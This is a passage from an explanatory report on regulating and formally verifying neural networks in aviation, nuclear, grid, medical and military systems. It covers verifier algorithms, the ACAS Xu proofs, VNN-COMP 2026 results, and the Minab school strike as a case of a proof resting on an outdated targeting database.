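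The limit on criticality matters more because it keeps neural networks out of the functions for which proofs would be most valuable. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept machine learning only in items below levels A and B. A proof could still support a level C system, but testing might be cheaper.

The NPA is not yet binding. The public could comment until March 2026, and Ryan reported that EASA had still not published its responses in September. A second proposal will connect the general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 sets of rules that EASA may amend, from aircraft design to air traffic control and airports. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the second proposal would follow in 2026, but it had not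 appeared by September.

EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also covers what EASA calls advanced automation, including operations with no human user present. Explicit rules may suit formal verification better than learned weights do, since an engineer can read them and trace them to requirements.

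### The joint standard and the American approach

Detailed methods are supposed to come from ED-324/ARP6983, which EUROCAE is writing with the American standards body SAE International. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use AI. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and gives a later target of 31 December 2026.

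The first issue of the standard will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in operation, and only up to level C. It leaves out information security and human factors, so it is unlikely to specify what an explanation for pilots should contain. The committee's presentation describes an approach based on performance thresholds and acceptable error, and does not mention formal methods. Developers who want to use a formal proof would probably have to present it as evidence for one of the standard's broader verification objectives.

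The FAA, the US regulator, has no general AI rules like those EASA has proposed. It prefers to learn from individual projects, and its 2024 roadmap calls for starting with less critical uses. Collins Aerospace volunteered an early case, a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, which the pilot can accept or reject. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. Collins and the FAA recorded the agreed method of compliance in an issue paper, a document that settles a new question for a particular project.

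The network was classified as level D software, for which DO-178C does not require engineers to trace source code to detailed requirements. The project shows that a regulator can approve a method for certifying a neural network, but it did not have to solve the traceability problem at the levels where it is most serious. An issue paper also does not automatically entitle other manufacturers to use the same method.

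Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about ED-324's emphasis on the development process and would prefer more attention to the finished model. The FAA expects developers to set requirements for six characteristics: precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confence, sensitivity and completeness of the data. These requirements suit formal methods fairly well. For example, a verifier can sometimes prove an upper limit on sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Expected error and level of confidence, however, are statistical and need representative data.

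Differences between the two regulators could make a manufacturer prepare two sets of evidence for one network. Both regulators accept DO-178C for conventional software. Bezzecchi and colleagues want them to also accept ED-324, though both have reservations about it. EASA's main concern is whether the standard will be ready in time for its own rules.

### AI under the general safety standards

For factories and other industrial sites, the closest equivalent is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety. It asks two questions about a system. One is how the AI affects safety. It may carry out the safety function itself, help engineers develop that function, affect it only indirectly, or have no influence on it. The other is how well existing methods can deal with the technology, for which the report defines three classes:

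- Class I: developers can follow existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that provide the necessary evidence.
- Class III: no known set of methods provides that evidence.

A short decision tree that closes a gas valve might be in Class I, because an engineer can read every branch and trace it to a requirement. A neural network for the same task would more likely be in Class II, if proofs, tests and an independent pressure switch together gave enough evidence. If the network only forecast demand and could not affect the valve, its class would hardly matter for safety.

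The report gives advice and contains no requirements that a company could certify against. Its successor from ISO and IEC, TS 22440, has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. All three were still drafts in 2025, and the specification would be voluntary even after publication.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators have sometimes demanded mathematical verification of ordinary software. Around 1990, Canada's regulator delayed licensing of the Darlington power station over the software in its emergency shutdown systems. Analysts had to write out mathematically what the code did and compare it with the requirements, largely by hand. The comparison was slow, but it was possible because the software had a narrow task and explicit requirements.

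In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They judge an application mainly by what would happen if the AI failed and by how much it can do without a person. A program that helps engineers search maintenance records would need much less evidence than one that adjusts a reactor's cooling. The regulators advise developers to build on established nuclear engineering principles, such as keeping several independent protections, and to consider how people will work with the AI. If a neural network controlled cooling, one such protection could be a separate, conventional system that shuts the reactor down at a fixed temperature. Engineers could formally verify that system even if they could not verify the network.

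The joint paper is advisory, but the underlying law is strict. US federal regulations, for example, incorporate parts of IEEE 603, a standard for nuclear safety systems, which requires that no single failure prevent a safety system from doing its job. An operator that used the same neural network in all four channels of a protection system would struggle to meet the purpose of that rule, because one unexpected input could mislead all four.

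### Electricity grids and industrial control

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in several countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and substations. They ask operators to understand the particular risks of AI, decide whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and safe fallbacks. They advise against letting large language models, the technology behind chatbots, make safety decisions. They warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails.

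CISA's guidance is voluntary and treats a lack of explainability as a risk to manage. An operator could provide better explanations, limit the AI to giving advice, or install an independent safety system. The independent system may be the better choice during a sudden loss of power, since control room staff would have little time to read an explanation.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the compulsory reliability standards for the North American electricity grid. In the United States, they become enforceable once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Companies that break them can face large fines. NERC wrote its main operating and security standards for people and computer systems in general, but some affect AI. One requires certified operators in the positions that control the grid in real time. Another, CIP-010, requires companies to record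 the software on important control systems and to authorise and check changes to it. Installing a retrained neural network could count as such a change.

The checks under CIP-010 concern security, so a utility could comply fully and still install a neural network that produces dangerous recommendations. Neither standard requires an explanation of the network's output or a proof about its behaviour. In the EU, point 2 of the AI Act's Annex III will impose broader duties on safety components in electricity supply from December 2027.

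## Deciding what to prove, what to test and what to leave to human judgement

To prove that a system complies with a rule, someone must first turn the rule into a statement that is either true or false of the system. Under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for a weapon's non-AI elements. The under secretary also works with the chief digital and AI officer on similar requirements for the department's ethical principles for AI. Standards committees, manufacturers and assessors do most of this work for civilian systems.

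Some legal rules can be translated into formal specifications almost word for word, but others lose much of their meaning, and an assessor who sees only the finished proof may not notice what was lost.

### The form of a provable statement

Most provable statements about a neural network f have the form

for every input x in X: if P(x), then Q(f(x))

X is the stated set of inputs, P is a condition on the input, and Q is a condition on the output. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, call P a precondition and Q a postcondition. For an insulin pump, X might contain every glucose history between 40 and 400 mg/dL, P might be "the latest reading is below 70", and Q might be "the dose is zero". The property would be refuted if the pump gave half a unit for even one history whose latest reading was 65.

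If X contained only readings above 80, no input would satisfy P, and the property would be vacuously true of any network, even one that gives insulin at 65. An assessor can catch this mistake by asking for one input in X that satisfies P.

Some properties compare two runs of the network, such as the earlier rule that extra insulin must not raise predicted glucose. Here x stands for a pair of inputs. Probabilistic requirements such as "detect 99% of tumours" do not fit the form and need to be tested on representative scans.

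### Four clauses

"The dose never exceeds the maximum" is the easiest kind of clause to translate. If the maximum is 5 units, the property is

for every x in X: f(x) ≤ 5

The engineer still has to ask what the doctor meant. Twelve doses of 4.8 units in an hour would each satisfy this property, and together they could kill the patient. If the doctor meant a limit on the hourly total, the property has to limit the sum of the last twelve doses. Either version captures the whole clause, because both concern numbers that the software computes. But somebody needs clinical evidence that the limit is right, and somebody has to test whether the pump delivers the doses the software commands.

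The time-and-area limit in Directive 3000.09 needs temporal logic, which can state what holds at each moment and in what order things happen. For the radar-hunting drone, with its square of 10 by 10 kilometres and its half hour, the property might be

always: if the drone is attacking, then either the target is inside the square and the time is at most 30 minutes, or the operator has renewed permission

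The directive requires the drone to complete its engagements within the limits. If the drone needs up to 40 seconds to dive onto a target, it must start the dive by 29 minutes and 20 seconds.

The software also only estimates where things are. If the estimate is never wrong by more than 50 metres, engineers can prove the property for a square set 50 metres inside the real one, and the true position will then lie inside the real square. An enemy who feeds the drone false satellite signals can make the error much larger than that, and then the proof no longer applies.

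Temporal logic can also express "eventually", which is easy to misuse. "If the operator orders a stop, the drone eventually stops" would be true of a drone that stopped an hour later. A useful property needs a deadline, such as two seconds.

Even a careful formula leaves out the part of the clause that requires engagements to be "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If the commander learns after ten minutes that refugees have entered the square, her intentions change, but the formula still permits attacks there until someone sends the drone an order.

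"Robust" loses far more. The directive requires weapons to be "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures", and their AI to be resilient in real-world settings and against attacks and spoofing. Researchers usually prove local robustness. For a given image x₀, it states that

for every x in which each pixel differs from x₀ by at most ε: f(x) and f(x₀) give the same class

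Pixel brightness typically runs from 0 to 255, so if ε is 2, the property covers only changes that nobody would see. It doesn't cover larger changes, such as a patch of smoke that alters thousands of pixels by 80, or a very slight camera movement that alters the pixels along a sharp edge by more than 100. A network that mistakes a truck for a radar can also be locally robust, as long as it makes the same mistake on nearly identical images.

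A useful network also cannot be locally robust around every possible image. Changing each pixel value by at most 2 per step can turn a picture of a radar into a picture of a truck in 128 steps. If the class stayed the same at every step, the network would give both pictures the same class. Engineers therefore prove the property around particular images, often from a test set, so the result depends on which images they choose.

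"Explainable by relevant personnel" cannot be translated into a property to prove, because it concerns what a person understands. An engineer could prove a substitute, such as that every output comes with a list of at most five features, or that the listed features guarantee the output. An officer might still misunderstand those features. A direct test of understanding could have officers study the explanations and predict how the drone will classify 20 new images, then compare their results with those of officers who had no explanations. Someone would then have to decide how many correct predictions are enough.

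| Clause | Property | What is lost | Other evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The dose never exceeds the maximum | f(x) ≤ 5 for every x in X | Nothing | Clinical evidence for the limit; tests of the pump |
| Attacks stay within a time and an area | Always: if attacking, then within the limits or with renewed permission | What the commander intends, especially if it changes | Trials with jammed and false position signals; trials with operators |
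| The system is robust | The class stays the same within distance ε of chosen images | Correctness; smoke, weather and decoys; the consequences of failure | Field trials, simulated attacks, hazard analysis |
| The technology is explainable by relevant personnel | None | The whole clause | Tests of what named staff understand |

A word in a requirement can also have several formal definitions. The Pentagon's ethical principles call for steps to "minimize unintended bias", and Dolcetti and colleagues describe two definitions of fairness that could apply. Group fairness requires similar rates of each outcome across groups, while individual fairness requires similar outputs for similar people. These can conflict, so whoever picks one to prove is making an ethical choice and should record the reasons.

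### The specification problem for perception

The dose and position properties can be stated precisely because their inputs are already meaningful numbers. A glucose reading of 60, for example, is low by definition. For a camera, engineers would want to prove that the network reports a pedestrian in every image that shows one. Stating that property precisely would require a formula for which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. Nobody has such a formula, and engineers who had one could run it instead of the network.

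Combatants are harder still to identify, because an image may not contain the relevant facts. Two men with the same type of jacket and rifle can look identical even if one is a soldier and the other is a farmer guarding his sheep. A soldier who is surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and the evidence of his surrender may be something he said on the radio.

*Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2022) proposes starting with a specification for the whole system instead of one for the perception network. For a car, the specification might be that it always stays at least two metres from any pedestrian. In a simulation, the pedestrian's position is a number, so engineers can state this requirement precisely without referring to pixels. They can then work backwards to determine how accurate the network has to be.

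*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) analyses an automatic braking system twice, once as if its neural network were always right and once as if it were always wrong. In situations where the car avoids a crash either way, the network's answer makes no difference to safety, so the search for dangerous mistakes can concentrate on situations where it does. This method finds failures but does not prove that none remain.

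*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that leaves the network out of the analysis and computes the weakest assumption about its outputs that would keep the rest of the system safe. The paper's example is an aircraft guided by a camera. For a car, the assumption might be that the network never misses the same pedestrian in five consecutive frames.

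That is an improvement, because testers can measure it. But someone still has to show that the network satisfies the assumption on real images. Misses tend to repeat, because a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk is just as hard to see in the next frame. If the network missed 1% of pedestrians in each frame and the misses were independent, five in a row would happen about once in 10 billion sequences. The true rate could be millions of times higher. The approach also needs a believable model of how pedestrians move, and a model of the whole world would be far more ambitious.

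Other researchers put learned concepts into the specification. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Xie, Kersting and Neider use a second network to define a concept such as "stop sign". The property becomes "if network g detects a stop sign, then network f orders the car to brake". *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses a model trained on captioned images so that engineers can write specifications with ordinary concepts. For example, they might require that any image the network classifies as a truck match "wheels" better than "wings".

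These properties are much closer to what a regulator cares about, but the proof shows only that two networks agree. If g fails to recognise people in wheelchairs as pedestrians, the precondition is false for them, and f can fail to respond to them without violating the property. Two networks trained on similar pictures are also likely to fail on the same cases.

Dolcetti and colleagues mention an approach that changes the set X instead. Researchers train a generative network to turn a state, such as an aircraft's position on a taxiway, into plausible camera images, then prove the property for every image the network can produce. This set is precisely defined and contains far more realistic images than a set of small pixel changes, but it is not guaranteed to include every condition the aircraft will meet in use, such as glare on a wet taxiway.

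All these methods either reduce how much is left undefined or move the undefined part somewhere easier to examine. None defines a pedestrian in a way that an assessor could check without looking at real images, so testing remains the main evidence for what a perception network recognises.

### How much testing can show

Testing works well for moderate failure rates. The formula used for the insulin doses gives the 95% upper limit p on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure:

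(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A manufacturer can collect the 30,000 medical scans needed to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Supporting an airliner failure rate of one per billion hours by testing is not practical, because it would take 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one unit, or 34 years with 10,000 units running continuously. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and a significant software update could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

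Butler and Finelli (1993) reached this conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also rejected multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs, because this assumes that the programs fail independently, and showing that to the necessary precision would take just as much testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, ask what an observer who starts with almost no opinion should believe after t hours without a failure. The probability of surviving another s hours is then

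t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. An observer would need to see about a billion failure-free hours to believe that the chance of failure in the next hour is one in a billion, unless other evidence had already made her confident.

A proof can provide such evidence, but it is only as reliable as its assumptions. Suppose engineers prove that a gas valve always closes when the measured pressure exceeds 80 bar, but the pressure sensor sticks once in 100,000 hours. The proof does not reduce the valve system's failure rate to one in a billion hours. The engineers would need better evidence about the sensor, or a second sensor of a different kind.

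Given these limits, proof is most valuable where the requirement is exact and failures must be extremely rare, as with a dose cap or the edge of a search area. Testing suits a perception network whose required error rate is moderate. If a perception network must fail less than once in a billion hours, neither proof nor testing can currently provide evidence that it does, and the sensible response is to change the design so that safety does not depend on the network alone.

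### The strike on a school in Minab

A proof can also rest on false assumptions about the world. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while a UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths and Iranian state media 168. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and supports targeting. With its help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

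Press reports broadly agree that an outdated record was central to the mistake. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), from Crust News, an outlet hostile to the Trump administration, summarises the preliminary finding published by the New York Times. According to that finding, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, took the coordinates from a database of the Defense Intelligence Agency. In that database the school building still belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound, although a wall had separated the two for a decade.

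Satellite images from 2018 showed the change, with brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. American intelligence analysts noticed it in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main database.

Nobody has reported that Maven's makers formally verified it, so Minab is not a case of a failed proof. But it shows what a proof would have left open. Suppose engineers had proved that

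for every site s: if Maven recommends s, then the database lists s as military

The software could have satisfied this property perfectly on 28 February. To conclude that every recommended site really was military, a planner would also need to know that

for every site s: if the database lists s as military, then s is military

This statement was false in Minab, Iran. No analysis of the software could have revealed that, because the statement is about a building. Someone had to look at the building or at recent pictures of it.

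The extent of the AI's contribution is disputed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, whose sources said that Maven had included the school among its recommended targets and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked their absence partly to staff cuts. It did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) is therefore too simple, and the article's summary also lists outdated intelligence and reduced staffing.

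David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but a human decision offers little protection if the person relies on the same wrong record. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target.

Specification writers can learn most from the dispute over who was supposed to notice the old data. CCTV reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, the staff were relying on a requirement that Palantir did not think it had to meet.

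Part of that requirement would be easy to write down:

for every site s: if Maven recommends s, then the database shows a check of s within the past 12 months

Engineers could prove that the software enforces this rule. In Minab, the rule might have forced someone to look again, if the date in the database reflected a real inspection and not an automatic renewal. A rule that compared records for contradictions would have missed the 2019 correction unless somebody had first connected the two systems. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them".

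The UN mission went further, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports its conclusion that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the compound next door caused the damage. That is compatible with the outdated record, since planners may have chosen the building for a reason that stopped being true years earlier. But according to Crust News, the mission considered the failure to update the database worse than negligence. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike, and by June was saying "Mistakes are made."

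The Pentagon's own inquiry reached Central Command in April, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026). By early July, military leaders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. CNN's sources criticised this, while a US official said the inquiry was meant to replace the review and needed more time because the failures went back years. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

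The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven's recommendation changed the outcome or planners would have attacked the school anyway, based on the old database.

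## Proving properties of a trained neural network

Once engineers have written a property in numbers, they can give it to a verifier along with the trained network. Most verifiers look for a counterexample, which is an input in the set the property covers for which the network breaks the property. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. If the verifier shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property. If it runs out of time first, the engineers still don't know whether the property holds.

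### A network small enough to verify by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both lie between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ + h₂

The property is that y never exceeds 1.2.

Bound propagation computes bounds on each unit's value, one layer at a time. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and so does h₂ for the same reason. The output is therefore at most 2. This bound is correct but inconclusive, because the calculation allows both units to reach 1 at once, even though h₁ reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0 and h₂ reaches 1 only when x₂ is 1.

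Better verifiers keep track of how each bound depends on the inputs. If the value z entering a unit lies between −1 and 1, the unit's output is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + 0.5 ≤ 1.5

That is tighter, because x₂ cancels out, but it still doesn't prove the property.

Exact methods use the fact that each unit is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, giving 0. Once both units are fixed, the output is a simple linear formula:

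| h₁ | h₂ | Output y | y is at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active | Active | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| Active | Inactive | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

The output is at most 1 in all four cases, so the property holds.

Branch and bound combines the two approaches. The verifier quickly computes the bound of 1.5, which is too high, so it splits the problem on h₁. If h₁ is inactive, y equals h₂, which is at most 1, so that half needs no further work. If h₁ is active, the bound is still 1.5, so the verifier splits again on h₂ and gets the first two rows of the table. In total it checks three cases instead of four. In a large network, closing a branch that still has 100 undecided units can avoid up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

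### Exact search and its cost

One way to search exactly is mixed-integer programming, in which a general-purpose optimiser handles both ordinary numbers and yes-or-no choices. Each unit gets a variable a, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. For a unit whose input z lies between −1 and 1, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ a, h ≤ z + 1 − a

Setting a to 1 forces h to equal z, and setting it to 0 forces h to equal 0. The optimiser then looks for the largest possible y.

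*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver designed for ReLU networks that extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Each unit gets one variable for its value before the ReLU and another for its value after, and the solver temporarily allows the two values to violate the ReLU relation. In the example, it would look for an input that makes y greater than 1.2. It might start with h₁ slightly above 1.2. Since x₁ − x₂ cannot exceed 1, it might then lower h₁ to 1 and raise h₂ to keep y above 1.2. But h₁ can equal 1 only if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and then h₂ must be 0. The solver keeps repairing such mismatches, and splits a unit into an active and an inactive case only after repairing that unit five times. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes the solver's successor, which began as a complete rewrite of Reluplex.

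In the worst case, a network with n undecided units has 2ⁿ cases. The simplest glucose forecaster that Kushner and colleagues tried has 16 units, so it has at most 65,536 cases, which a computer can check quickly. With 300 undecided units there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

A cleverer algorithm probably cannot avoid this growth for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, which puts it among a large family of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is always fast. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 1 for true or 0 for false, then

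1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise, and it needs only one ReLU. A network made of such pieces has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every such puzzle.

Trained networks are usually much easier to verify than the worst case, and tighter bounds make them easier still. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) shows how to use the verifier's splits to tighten its bounds. Suppose the verifier is on the branch where x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. It can add β(x₁ − x₂) to an upper bound for any β ≥ 0, and the bound stays valid because the added term is never negative on that branch. Some values of β lower the formula's maximum, which gives a tighter bound. A graphics processor can search for good values quickly, without calling a slower solver. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines this method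 with branch and bound, and for smaller networks it also uses mixed-integer programming.

### Collision advice for unmanned aircraft

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype uses 45 neural networks to compress a table of advice from more than 2 GB, which is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, to less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes as inputs the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

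Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a bad answer between the tested points. Katz and colleagues tried to prove ten properties:

| Property | Result | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks; 4 timed out | 110 hours |
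| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. If the other aircraft is directly ahead, in two kinds of encounter, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for all 42 networks tested | 11 hours |
| 5. If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
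| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | Not applicable |
| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Refuted for 1 network | 11 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent in three other regions | Each proved for 1 network | 83 hours |

The 41 proofs of the first property took about 1.5 million splits in total, or roughly 37,000 per network, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. After splitting on about a tenth of the units, the solver could often determine from the bounds whether each remaining unit was active.

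The two refuted properties failed for different reasons. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, because the network's output differed from the original table, and the developers planned to retrain it. The 35 failures of property 2 turned out to be acceptable, and they helped to reveal a mistake in the specification. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" can score badly even when the other aircraft is far away.

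Nine years later, these networks are an easy test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers each decided all 186 cases for these networks, proving the property in 139 and refuting it in 47. There are more cases than in the 2017 paper because the competition checks the first four properties on all 45 networks, as some of the same researchers did in later work. Each verifier had at most 116 seconds per case, and the fastest often needed about two seconds. Some of the improvement comes from newer hardware, but much of it comes from better bounds.

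All of these proofs concern single pieces of advice. Showing that an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision requires a proof about the whole control loop, because the outcome also depends on how both aircraft move.

### What verifiers could solve in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for tools that verify neural networks. The organisers run each tool on hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, with 16 sets of problems in the main track. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 sets. α,β-CROWN won both editions.

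In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 92%. Developers at Stony Brook University had the AI coding tool Claude Code write Vibecheck in two months. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA List, came third overall and solved 79%.

A manufacturer should not read 94% as its own chance of success. The competing teams vote on which problem sets enter the main track. Some designers also remove problems that are too easy, and they choose the time limits. The results for particular sets are more useful. This table gives the winner's results on several of them:

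| Networks | Parameters in the largest | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Power-flow prediction | 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
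| VGGNet-16 photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on its operations as well as its size. The winner proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, an old image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of these properties allowed only a single pixel to change. It could not settle 77 of 200 questions about vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters, because transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. All of these networks are much smaller than language models with billions of weights.

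The traffic sign results are discouraging for certifying neural networks that read camera images. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, and the winning tool found counterexamples to at least 36.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One problem set uses image classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, the more accurate of two networks classified 85% of the test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove only 60% both correct and robust. It ran out of time on 14%, even with 1,000 seconds per image. For changes of up to 8 levels, the share proved correct and robust fell to about 35%, and ordinary accuracy fell to about 57%, which a hospital would be unlikely to accept in a scanner.

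### Medical chatbots and power grids

Two of the competition's problem sets come closer to regulated uses. One concerns filters for chatbots, including a filter meant to reduce harmful medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, treated as a point in 30-dimensional space, and a small network with 128 hidden units assigns that point to one of two classes. For each of many sentences, the researchers generated versions with the same meaning and computed the smallest box containing all their points. The property to be proved is that the network assigns every point in the box to the correct class.

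α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 questions in this set, with a limit of 20 seconds each. It proved 418 and refuted 662. These figures combine the medical filter with another that detects when a user asks whether the chatbot is human.

With a failure rate of 61%, it's hard to say how many of the failures matter, because each counterexample is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that produces that point. A proof covers only the inputs inside the box, and a patient may phrase a question in a way that falls outside it. The proof also covers only the small network, not the language model that produces its inputs. A developer should therefore test how often the filter misclassifies real sentences.

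The other set comes from electricity supply. Grid operators repeatedly solve an optimisation problem to decide how much each generator should produce. A neural network can predict the answer faster, but the prediction may break physical limits. A second component attached to the network therefore calculates how badly each prediction violates the limits on power balance, transmission lines, generators and voltage. The property to be proved is that the worst violation stays within a tolerance when demand changes by a given amount.

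α,β-CROWN proved 62 of these 69 properties and refuted 6. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, settled only 48, partly because the calculations involve sines and cosines as well as ReLUs.

These results show that verifiers can handle the mathematics, but not that the predictions are safe for a grid. Ladner and colleagues explain that the designers adjusted the demand changes and tolerances according to how easily a simple attack could find a violation, which makes for good test problems. A grid operator would have to base both on the grid itself, for example on the largest recorded demand swing and the voltage at which equipment starts to fail.

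### Randomised smoothing

Exact proofs are often impractical for large image classifiers. Randomised smoothing offers a weaker guarantee without analysing the network's weights. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) presented the best-known form of this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

To classify a scan, the method makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. If one answer is far more common than the others, a small change to the scan cannot alter the result, because the noisy copies of the changed scan are statistically almost the same as those of the original.

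Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. If p is above one half, the vote stays the same for every change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness measured on a scale from 0 to 1. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

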